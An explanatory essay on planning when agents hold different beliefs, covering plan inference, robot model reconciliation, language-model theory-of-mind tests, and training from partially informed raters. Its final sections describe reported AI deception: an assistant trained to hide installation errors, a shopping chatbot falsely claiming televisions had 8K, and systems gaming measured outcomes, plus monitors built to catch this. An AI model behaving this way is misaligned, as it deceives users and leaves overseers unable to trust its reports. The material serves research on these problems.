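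Pollack's definition doesn't require the beliefs to be true, so the user has a plan despite Tom's job. It also doesn't require the plan to be sensible. Deleting the file would stop Tom from reading it, and all the beliefs in that plan would be true, but the user would lose his mail. The definition covers what someone is planning and whether it would work, but not the plan's drawbacks or the alternatives to it, which also affect whether the plan is rational.

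### A plan that fails and a plan the observer thinks will fail

Pollack calls a plan invalid if at least one of the beliefs in it is false and, as a result, the agent can't do everything he intends. Whether a plan is invalid therefore depends on the facts. But an observer *judges* a plan invalid when she attributes to the agent a belief she doesn't share, so her judgment depends on her own information.

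A plan can work even when an observer judges it invalid. Suppose Tom stopped being system manager this morning, and nobody has told the help desk. The user's plan would now work, but the help desk would still judge it invalid and tell the user not to bother. Pollack was more interested in the observer's judgment, because people answering questions can rely only on their own beliefs. In a footnote, she adds that her account assumes observers always take their own beliefs to be complete and correct. She thought this was reasonable for a question-answering system, but she also thought a more general conversational system would have to drop the assumption and sometimes correct itself.

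The observer can find different faults in the plan, and each calls for a different answer.

| What the observer thinks | A helpful answer |
|---|---|
| The plan will work | Give the command |
| The user can't set the permissions that way | Say so, and suggest moving the file to a password-protected directory |
| He can set them, but this won't keep Tom out | Give the command, but warn him that it won't stop the system manager |
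| He can't set them, and it wouldn't keep Tom out anyway | Tell him both |
| He can't set them, and nothing else will keep Tom out | Tell him that neither the act nor the goal is possible |
| She can't see why he thinks it would work | Ask what he means |

Pollack calls an act *unexecutable* if the agent can't do it, and a plan *ill-formed* if its acts won't lead to one another or to the goal as the agent expects. A plan can have either fault or both. She calls a question *incoherent* when the observer can't make sense of the plan behind it. Her example is someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on his head.

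Incoherence is easy to confuse with ill-formedness, because in both cases the observer thinks that the act won't achieve the goal. When a plan is merely ill-formed, the observer can see where the agent went wrong, as when someone phones the hospital after Kathy has gone home. The mail question becomes incoherent if the user and the observer both know that Tom is a member of the faculty, because the observer then can't understand why the user expects to keep him out by letting the faculty in.

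So the observer has to find a further belief that explains why the user expects his plan to work. She herself believes that restricting a file to a group keeps someone out if he isn't in the group and isn't the system manager. There are two ways to explain the user's mistake:

- He knows this rule but doesn't know that Tom is the system manager. She should tell him about Tom's job.
- He knows Tom's job but doesn't know that the rule has an exception for system managers. She should tell him about the exception.

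The plan fails for the same reason either way, but telling the user something he already knows wouldn't help him. Pollack's program, SPIRIT, looked for explanations by assuming that the user believed its own rules, or versions of those rules with a condition missing. It was a demonstration that handled only a few key examples, and it always gave the fullest answer it could because it had no way to determine what was relevant. The program shows that software can draw these distinctions, but Pollack reports no test of whether the answers helped anyone.

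An ill-formed plan can be rational given the agent's beliefs, as it was for the man who mistook petrol for gin. An incoherent plan may also be rational given the agent's beliefs, because the observer may just not know enough about him. Pollack notes that standing on one's head would make sense if Kathy were hanging upside down in gravity boots. But in her account, the observer needs some reason to think the user believes this, and may not assume it just to make his plan sensible.

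### A robot that takes the long way round

In the mail example, the observer knows more than the agent. The reverse is common when people supervise robots. In a standard research scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a human commander outside follows it on a map made before the disaster. The robot can see what has changed, so it may reject a route that looks best on her map.

Suppose the robot has to reach a room by one of three routes. Before it leaves, the commander sees its chosen route on her map. The invented figures give the time for each route in minutes.

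| Route | On the commander's map | On the robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Along the corridor | 5 | 30, including 25 to clear rubble that blocks the way |
| Through the workshop | 8 | 16, including 8 to clear rubble |
| Around the outside | 12 | 12 |

The robot's best plan is to go around the outside, but to the commander this wastes seven minutes. She and the robot have the same goal and both rank the routes by time, but they have different beliefs about the world.

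*Explicable planning* avoids the disagreement by changing the plan. The robot considers the plans it can carry out and chooses the one that is best in the observer's model, which is her picture of the situation and of what the robot can do. Here it would take the corridor. The commander would approve, but the robot would need 30 minutes instead of 12, and if she timed it, she would soon want an explanation anyway.

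*Model reconciliation* keeps the plan and changes the observer's model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it as a search for corrections that make the robot's plan look better to the observer. The most useful kind is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in her model too. Let M be her model, p* the robot's best plan, C(p, M) the cost of a plan p in M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot then looks for the smallest set of corrections E for which

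C(p*, M + E) = C*(M + E)

If the robot tells the commander only about the rubble in the corridor, the workshop will look best to her, at eight minutes. If it tells her only about the workshop, she will still prefer the corridor. So it has to mention both, but it can leave out a collapsed ceiling upstairs, which doesn't affect the choice. To find the smallest set of facts to mention, a program starts with the observer's model and tries changes until the robot's plan comes out best.

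The observer may also be wrong about the robot itself. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a one-armed robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this expects it to pick up a block and drive off, so the tucking looks pointless to him. He is wrong about three things, but the robot only needs to tell him that it can't move until its arm is tucked. If it told him only that it has to crouch, he would wonder why it didn't crouch without tucking its arm.

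A short explanation may not be enough for a long working relationship, because a correction the robot makes to explain a later plan can make the earlier plan look bad again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can invalidate.

All this assumes that the robot knows what is on the commander's map. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops this assumption. The robot learns the person's model through dialogue, offering an explanation and using the response to choose the next one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes another solution, giving an explanation that would work for every model the person might have.

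### When explaining is worth the trouble

Explanations take time and attention, and a robot in a collapsed building may have a poor radio link. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, therefore let the robot choose its plan and its explanation together. It looks for a plan that will be optimal in the observer's corrected model and that minimises

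number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

The weight α is how much an extra minute of travel matters compared with one more correction, so one correction counts as much as 1/α extra minutes. The table shows the total cost of each option in the example.

| Plan | If a correction costs 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, with two corrections | 14 | 32 | 52 |
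| Workshop, with one correction | 17 | 26 | 36 |
| Corridor, with none | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The robot should take its best route and explain it fully if a correction takes less than four minutes. If one takes more than 14 minutes, the robot should take the corridor without comment. In between, it should tell the commander about the corridor and go through the workshop, a compromise that is neither the robot's best plan nor the one she originally expected.

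The robot could also go around the outside without explaining why. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) allows for this by adding a penalty for whatever still looks wrong to the observer after the explanation. Suppose each correction takes two minutes, and an unexplained detour adds three because the commander stops to query it. Going around the outside then takes 15 minutes without an explanation and 16 with a full one, so the robot saves a minute by leaving the commander's misunderstanding uncorrected.

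### What people made of the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people in a study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first of two experiments, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate with a faulty map by marking corrections on it. Twelve participants only had to ensure that the route was correct and optimal on the corrected map, and they mostly corrected every difference. The other 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest sufficient set of corrections. Both groups were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some participants added notes, such as ones comparing the route with alternatives.

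In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best one or just one that would work. They won 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation, and could pass without penalty. Those who asked for an explanation usually went on to give the right answer. This is good evidence that people can understand a plan from a list of corrections. However, the corrections always matched the robot's map, and that map counted as accurate in the game, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would notice a false correction.

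In the study, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 units on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. By these averages, a full explanation is best if each correction costs less than 2 units, a compromise is best between 2 and 7.5, and a fully explicable plan is best above 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

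Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time, even though the route was the best one on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route. The formal definitions assume that the observer can plan as well as the robot. A real commander may doubt a sensible plan because she hasn't compared all the routes, and correcting her map won't resolve that doubt.

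### When the robot has the wrong map

Suppose a crew cleared the corridor an hour ago, and the commander knows this but the robot doesn't. The robot tells her that rubble blocks the corridor and the workshop. If she believes it, she will accept that going around the outside is best. This meets the definition of a successful reconciliation because the two models now agree about the plan, even though both are wrong. The robot will still take 12 minutes to make a five-minute trip.

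The definition allows only corrections that match the robot's model. This rules out some lies, such as telling the commander that the outside route takes four minutes, which would win her over with one correction instead of two. It doesn't rule out honest mistakes. In a footnote, *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) defends the assumption that the robot's model is correct, because a robot that knew its model was wrong should already have updated it. That is fair, but it doesn't cover errors the robot hasn't noticed. Pollack similarly assumed that the observer was correct. Her observer was a program, and here the agent is a robot, so both approaches assume that the machine is right and the person is wrong.

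Even so, explaining has an advantage over explicable planning here, because it tells the commander what the robot believes, and she can reply that the corridor is clear. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that the person might negotiate to change the robot's model instead of accepting the correction. A robot that silently took the corridor to match her expectations would also find it clear, but only because her map happened to be right. If rubble did block the corridor, she would have approved a 30-minute trip without hearing about a 12-minute one.

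When the robot and the commander disagree, someone has to decide whom to believe, and models that treat each map as certain can't help with this. Let p be the probability that rubble blocks the corridor. The corridor then takes 30p + 5(1 − p) minutes on average, so the outside route is better if p is above 0.28. If the robot last saw the corridor two hours ago and the commander heard from the crew 30 minutes ago, p may well be below 0.28. The robot should therefore tell her when and how it learned about the rubble instead of only correcting her map.

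Some newer work allows corrections in both directions. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a formal account that separates what is true from what the agent knows, covers agents with false beliefs, and lets the user correct the agent's model. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, assume that neither the person nor the robot starts with complete information. The person can interrupt the robot, and the robot can ask about anything unexpected the person does. A language model then identifies which of them is missing a fact. The process ends when each can predict the other's behaviour closely enough. In the experiment they propose, a person and a robot host a dinner party, each knowing things the other doesn't. Since everything they know is true, the experiment would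 test how well they share information but not how they settle a contradiction.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with contradictions. It describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people who can't easily use their own arms. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records to find the mismatch. The robot may have no record of that kind of object, may not have detected this particular one, may not have learned the action, or may have a record that a condition for the action isn't met. The user may also be wrong to think there is a problem. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's record.

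Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It always correctly explained why the robot hadn't registered an object. It identified the missing condition 79 percent of the time, and its suggested fixes were right 78 percent of the time. A model that saw only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse on all three tasks, so the explanations depended on the robot's own records. Some errors came from obscure labels, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a glossary of these terms raised the success rate for identifying the missing condition from 79 to 92 percent. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

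If the user insists that an object is there, this system may check the camera image or suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the object to the robot's records anyway. Trusting the user seems reasonable when she is sitting next to the object, but less so when the user is a commander with an old map. In *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a language model proposes a kind of mismatch that might explain a failure and the evidence that would confirm it. The system doesn't rely on either side's word, and accepts a diagnosis only after checking it against verified information about the surroundings. In the corridor case, this would mean sending someone to look.

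### Language models and hidden mistakes

People now give language-model agents instructions based on false beliefs, much as Pollack's user did. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a user asks an agent to install a software package that is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one he is using. Installing it again follows his instruction but doesn't fix the error. A better agent would check which environment is active and switch to the right one. *BASIS* points out that an agent may correctly describe a user's false belief when asked about it and still carry out the instruction literally. An agent therefore needs to use what it infers about the user's beliefs when deciding what to do, as SPIRIT did when choosing an answer.

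False beliefs can also hide what someone wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a user who asks a banking chatbot to pay his rent. He doesn't ask for a credit card payment at the end of the month because he expects the chatbot to schedule one. Instead, it pays immediately from his current account, leaving him overdrawn. Given the plan he had in mind, the chatbot could have inferred what he left unsaid.

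To see how well language models do this, Sikes and Sreedharan created 500 planning problems in which a simulated person had listed only some of their goals and was mistaken about the starting situation. The models saw both versions of the situation and the plan the person expected, and had to name all the person's goals. None of the models asked a question first, though the researchers had directly asked them for an answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew the goals answered them.

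The questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. With otherwise identical instructions, Gemma-4-26B named exactly the right goals in 13 percent of block-stacking problems without questions and 42 percent with them. On planetary rover problems, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52 percent to 37 percent when questions were added. Across all the problems, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 11 to 36 percent. The simulated person sometimes listed the missing goals outright, so the gains partly reflect models being told the answer. It also sometimes gave false information, which may explain some of the losses.

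## Meeting plans made for people who know different things

Three people, A, B and C, need to meet for an hour and have told each other that they are all free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then finds out that she can't make 14:00 and tells only A. C finds out that he can't make 15:00 and also tells only A. Each of them has to propose the earliest time that, as far as they know, everyone can attend. A should propose 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00.

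Only 16:00 would work, but C has no reason to pass over 14:00, because the last thing he heard was that B was free then. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* to illustrate a test of whether language models can plan for people who know different things. A model that answered 16:00 for all three would have the right meeting time but the wrong proposals for B and C. The researchers know both what each person has heard and what is true, so they can score every plan twice, once against each, whereas Pollack's observer could judge a plan only by her own beliefs.

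### Calendars, households and five scores

Half of the test adapts calendar tasks from *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), in which assistants with private calendars have to message each other to arrange meetings. In the new version, one model reads the whole story and writes a separate plan for each of five people. Each plan has to fit five meetings into sixteen time slots, and some existing commitments can be moved for a penalty. Everyone begins by sharing their calendar. Two people then learn that a commitment they thought they could move is fixed. In the public version of each story, they tell everyone. In the private version, they both tell the same colleague and no one else.

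A plan gives each meeting m its own slot s_m. Its cost on person a's information is

Cost_a = Σ_m c_a(m, s_m)

where c_a(m, s) is what a believes it would cost the people in meeting m to clear slot s. The best plan for a is the cheapest one that moves nothing a believes to be fixed. There are no probabilities in the formula because nobody doubts the calendars they know about. Everyone also remembers perfectly and believes exactly what their evidence supports, so the belief version and the evidence version of "the agent's information" always agree. Real colleagues would sometimes wonder whether an old calendar was still accurate.

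In one private story, B's commitment in slot 8 and C's in slot 0 become fixed, and only D hears about both. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, proposed one plan for A, B, C and E and a different one for D.

| Plan for | Cost on that person's information | Lowest possible cost | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and E | 14 | 14 | No |
| B | Moves a commitment B knows is fixed | 15 | No |
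| D | 22 | 15 | Yes |

A, C and E made the best plan they could with what they knew, but it fails because it puts a meeting in B's slot 8. The same plan is irrational for B, who knows about the problem. D's plan would work, but it costs 7 more than it needs to. Moving the failed plan's first meeting from slot 8 to slot 4 would have produced a working plan that costs 15.

The other half of the test takes place in a simulated house, where Alice and Bob move objects between rooms. Suppose Alice sees a book on a shelf, later sees Bob carrying it, and leaves the room before he puts it on a bench. The test measures five things, which this example can illustrate:

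- World: where the book is (on the bench).
- Access: the locations Alice has seen or heard about (the shelf and Bob's hands).
- Belief: where Alice now thinks the book is (with Bob).
- Decision: what Alice should do given that belief, such as whom to ask for the book.
- Execution: whether the plan succeeds when somebody carries it out.

The researchers asked the model these questions in separate requests, so that a mistake in one answer couldn't cause a mistake in the next. They also ran two kinds of control. In one, they told the model which evidence each person had, but it still had to work out the beliefs. In the other, they supplied the correct beliefs, so the model only had to make the decision. A model that does well only when given the beliefs has trouble working them out, and one that does badly even then has trouble using them.

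### Correct beliefs and poor plans

Yin and colleagues tested three open Qwen3.5 models of different sizes and one commercial model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared each model's answers about people's beliefs with the plans it gave, using 91 calendar stories for which all six models had given complete answers to both requests. Each story had five people, making 455 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 got the beliefs right in every case but found the best plan in only 309 (67.9 percent). Qwen3.5-27B got the beliefs right in 440 cases and found the best plan in 400. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got the beliefs right in only 66 cases but found the best plan in 227.

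That last result is possible because the belief score is strict. Each person has beliefs about 80 calendar entries, and one error makes the whole answer about that person wrong, even if the entry makes no difference to the plan. The score needs to be this strict because a model that ignored what people had heard and copied the true calendars would still get 394 of the 400 entries in a private story right. Under the strict score, it would be right about only one person in five, the colleague who had heard everything.

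The next table shows how often each model found the best plan when it had to work out the beliefs from the story, and when the researchers supplied them. It covers 67 stories, or 335 plans per column.

| Model | From the story | Beliefs supplied in words | Beliefs supplied in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89% | 84% | 90% |
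| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81% | 78% | 84% |

Supplying the beliefs helped the smallest model most, though it still failed more often than it succeeded. Claude could already report the beliefs, but it improved too, perhaps because it no longer had to work them out while searching for a plan. With the beliefs supplied in words, it still missed the best plan 76 times. In 43 of those cases, its plan fit everything the person knew but was less efficient than it could have been. These failures of optimisation give no sign that Claude confused one person's information with another's, so the 67.9 percent figure understates how well it keeps people's perspectives apart.

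In the household tasks, Claude was much less reliable about beliefs, getting 71.2 percent of entries right. This rose to 92.3 percent when it was told which evidence each person had. Its mistakes were mostly about people who had learned nothing new. It was wrong about 35.7 percent of the beliefs that should have stayed the same and only 7.6 percent of those that should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite weakness, with error rates of 4.4 percent for beliefs that should have stayed the same and 15.9 percent for those that should have changed.

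Given the correct beliefs, the 9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 216 of 218 questions about where a person would look for an object, and the other models answered all of them correctly. The models had more trouble running the household, which required them to assign jobs to Alice and Bob, pass on information and send them to explore, with at most 20 decisions. Supplying the beliefs raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed from 22 to 30 out of 40. The 9-billion-parameter model completed two tasks without the beliefs and one with them, because in 35 of the 40 attempts it kept sending people to explore and never assigned a job.

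The researchers also ran three simple scripts on 43 household tasks. One script assigned jobs based on where people believed things were, and it completed 42 tasks. Another used the objects' real locations and completed only 13, and a third sent people to explore first and completed 39. Part of the gap comes from the rules, which require a job to name the place where the person already believes the object is. But people who give instructions face a similar constraint. Someone who doesn't know the book has moved needs to be told, or to go and look, before a plan that starts at the bench makes sense to them.

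### When the same plan is best for everyone

Yin and colleagues point out a weakness in their own calendar scores. They scored the plan that was best given all the facts against each person's information. On the 97 stories for which every model produced complete plans, that plan was also the best given the person's information in 466 of 485 cases, or 96.1 percent. A program that planned from the true calendars without tracking who knew what would therefore have outscored every model except Gemini.

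In the public stories, the two standards can't differ because everybody knows everything. In the private stories, they overlap because people are wrong only about whether one or two commitments can move. A plan that actually works leaves those commitments alone, so it is equally good according to everyone's calendars. It falls short for A only if A's calendar allows a better plan that uses a slot that is really blocked, as with slot 8 above. In the opening example, by contrast, the time that is actually best is the right proposal for only one of the three people.

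That leaves 19 cases, from six tasks, in which the best plan based on the person's information has a lower cost than the best plan based on the actual state of the world. Only these cases can show whether a model planned with the person's information instead of its own. Subtracting them from the totals gives each model's score on the other 466.

| Model | Best plans where the two standards agree | Best plans where they differ |
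|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64 of 466 (14%) | 0 of 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 252 of 466 (54%) | 0 of 19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 417 of 466 (89%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 324 of 466 (70%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 466 of 466 (100%) | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 383 of 466 (82%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |

Every model except Gemini did worse when the standards differed. The drop was clearest for the 9-billion-parameter model, which found the best plan more than half the time when planning from the true calendars would have led to it, but never when it would not. This suggests that its successes had little to do with taking anyone's perspective. The evidence about Claude and GPT is weaker because several of the 19 cases come from the same task, so one difficult set of calendars could account for much of the drop.

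The study is a preprint. The researchers used one fixed seed and did not repeat any runs, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance. The Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off while the commercial models used a medium setting, so comparisons between the two groups are unreliable. The stories are artificial, since real colleagues rarely know each other's entire calendars. A better test would keep the same tasks but choose private changes that made the two standards differ more often.

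### Acting on what a partner knows

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, tested agents that had to work together in a simulated house. Each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. The researchers scored whether the team finished its task, and afterwards asked each agent what its partners knew. They kept only tasks that agents could finish when they all had all the information, so failures were unlikely to come from trouble with doors or furniture.

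On the harder half of the tasks, seven models completed the task in about 5 percent of attempts and answered the belief questions correctly in 45.0 percent on average. None of them completed any task in all three attempts. The gap between the two rates is large, but the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro showed the opposite gap, completing the task in 39.2 percent of attempts but answering the belief questions correctly in only 27.5 percent.

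Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures and traced 37 to poor coordination over information. In one, the only agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. A model acting for A in the opening example would make the same kind of mistake if it worked out that only 16:00 was possible and let B and C go on proposing earlier times.

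Models can do better when they control the whole situation. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs, true or false, by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. When the goal included a false belief, it was about as good at producing the beliefs as at answering questions about them. But the characters did nothing on their own, so GPT-5 never had to predict what a partner was about to do or decide which partner most needed a message.

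Judging someone's choice also requires a model to use what that person knew. In a story from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5 percent of the questions about knowledge, 64.4 percent about behaviour and 40.0 percent about reasonableness. Guessing would score 50 percent. The characters always act sensibly given what they know, so GPT-5 faulted most of them for ignoring facts they could not have known. However, a model that called every action reasonable would get full marks on the reasonableness questions, which is a flaw in the design.

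Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) warn in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that AI systems that assess people's conduct in legal or medical settings could make this mistake systematically. Reminding a model what a person knows sometimes helps. When Gu and colleagues showed models their own answers about what the character knew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on reasonableness rose from 24.9 to 84.1 percent, while GPT-4o's rose only from 15.3 to 42.2 percent. In *BASIS*, solutions to users' problems from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13 points higher on average when it was instructed to infer the user's beliefs and use them.

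A model can get better at predicting what people will do while getting worse at judging whether they acted reasonably. When Saxena and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B a related question with its answer before each test question, its accuracy rose from 28.9 to 66.0 percent on predictions but fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent on judgments.

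## An AI's plan rated by someone who sees less than it does

When a language model wrongly calls Mary unreasonable for buying the crisps, the mistake has no further effect. But when developers use ratings to train an AI system, a mistaken rating changes how the system behaves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers or plans and pick the better one. Developers train a program called a *reward model* to predict these choices, then adjust the AI system until its plans score highly. The system learns to make plans that look good to the raters, based on what the raters know.

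Developers therefore have to decide whose information the training will use. They have three main options:

- The evaluator's forecast. Someone scores the plan without knowing how it turned out. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), for example, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for research experiments and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores them.
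- The evaluator's view after the outcome. Someone scores the plan after seeing its consequences, real or simulated.
- The outcome itself. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to make predictions from what people knew at the time, and rewards it according to what then happened.

Rewarding outcomes doesn't teach a system to act on facts it can't see. Suppose an AI rescuer trains on thousands of simulated floods, with the ten miners equally often in each shaft, and its reward is the number of survivors. It learns to block neither shaft, because that saves the most miners on average. The rewards depend on where the miners are, but the plan it learns is the best one given its own information.

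### A log without errors

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. Let s be the complete record of an attempt, O(s) the part the rater sees, and V(s) the attempt's real value. After seeing O(s), the rater gives each possible record s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). Her rating is

R(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) × V(s′)

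This applies the expected value formula from the petrol case to the rater's information. Training favours the plan with the highest average R, which may not have the highest average V.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. Suppose the installation works half the time, whatever the assistant does. A working installation is worth 10, and a failure with an error message is worth 0. A failure with the message hidden is worth −5, because the user finds out later, at a worse moment. When the log shows no errors, the rater is 90 percent sure that the installation worked, so she rates the outcome 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5.

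| Plan | Real value on average | Rating on average |
|---|---|---|
| Show any errors | 5 | 4.25 |
| Hide any errors | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Show any errors, and prove each success with a long report | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is the worst of the three plans and gets the best rating. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the plan gets its higher rating by making the rater overestimate it more. The long report takes time to read, which lowers its value by 1 whenever the installation works. If the assistant had no way to hide errors but the rater still suspected that it might, training would choose the long report over the better plan of showing errors. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They prove that if the top-rated plan is worse than the best plan and rated higher, it must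 have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same record always looks the same to the rater.

This can happen even if the rater isn't gullible. Her 90 percent is exactly right for an assistant that hides one failure in nine. Suppose she keeps checking how often a log without errors means success, and lowers her estimate as the assistant hides more failures. If it hid all of them, such a log would mean success only half the time, and she would rate it 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5. Hiding errors would still score better than showing them, because she rates an honest error message at 0. The long report, at 4.5, would now beat both, so her lower estimate would lead the assistant to overjustify instead of following the best plan. Knowing which plan the assistant was following would help her far more, because she would then rate showing errors at 5 and hiding them at 2.5.

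### Allowing for what the rater can't see

A training system that knew the rater's beliefs exactly could try to correct for her limited view by working backwards from her ratings to her values. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, but that in other cases different values would produce the same ratings. For example, a second rater might have the same beliefs but value a working installation at 9 and a hidden failure at 4. She would also rate a log without errors at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. But hiding errors really is better for her, at 6.5 on average against 4.5, perhaps because she hates error messages. The training system couldn't distinguish the two raters by collecting more ratings of the same logs.

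In four small experiments, the standard method never found the best plan, while a method that corrected for the rater's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings weren't enough to determine what the rater valued. A real system would also have to estimate those beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats people's beliefs and goals as hidden from the system, and finds that the benefit of modelling such hidden states depends on how accurate the estimates are.

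Another solution is to give the evaluation more information. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to language-model agents. It restates the earlier result that a worse plan can get the top rating only if the rater's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in real value. In the software example, the rater overrates hiding errors by 6 and underrates showing them by 0.75. Together these favour hiding by 6.75, more than the 2.5 it loses in real value. Li and colleagues add a monitor that reads the complete record and reports any deception, and a verifier that checks each report before the agent is penalised. To deter hiding in the software example, the average penalty would have to be more than 4.25, the difference between the two ratings. In their experiments with small models, this approach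 reduced deception even when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

But the verifier must be fairly accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, any system that performs well across the situations the theorem covers will give the answers the evaluator believes, even where they are false. Asking the assistant whether the installation worked therefore doesn't solve the problem if developers train its answers on the same log.

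### Rating advice after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study advice, which people usually rate before they know whether it was any good. They trained shopping chatbots that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The researchers scored the real benefit as −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature she needed and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by what she paid.

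A language model played the customers and rated the chatbot. In one version, it gave its rating straight after the conversation. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call *hindsight simulation*, it first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer finding out whether her television had 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings got mostly top marks, but the real benefit averaged −0.71. In one conversation, it claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings raised the average benefit to +0.18. Tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

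They then tested with 200 people the chatbots trained in each way, and each person rated the advice twice. Before the second rating, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
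| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so immediate ratings did not show which one was misleading them. This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when customers can easily check what they were told, such as whether a television has 8K. It is weaker evidence that hindsight helps with advice whose results depend on luck. Good medical advice can turn out badly, and outcome bias might then make raters too harsh.

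Raters also have to wait long enough for problems to appear. Liang and colleagues give a formula for the largest error that stopping early can cause. Suppose each step of a plan earns between 0 and 1 points, and each counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. Raters who stop after 10 steps could then misjudge the difference between two plans by up to 3.1 points. If they stop after 50 steps, the error would be less than 0.05 points.

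Hindsight simulation works by keeping the simulated consequences independent of what the chatbot says. A chatbot can persuade a customer that a television has 8K, but that doesn't change what the simulator shows her afterwards. The simulator can be the chatbot's own underlying model, as long as it ignores the conversation. In one test, using the chatbot's own model gave an average benefit of +0.12, compared with +0.18 for the larger simulator.

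### Approval that ignores results

Rewarding results is also risky, because the system may learn to influence the results that people measure. Suppose an early step in a task is useless in itself but lets the system collect 10 undeserved points three steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early step with those later points, so the system learns to take that step. A human overseer might never notice how the steps are connected.

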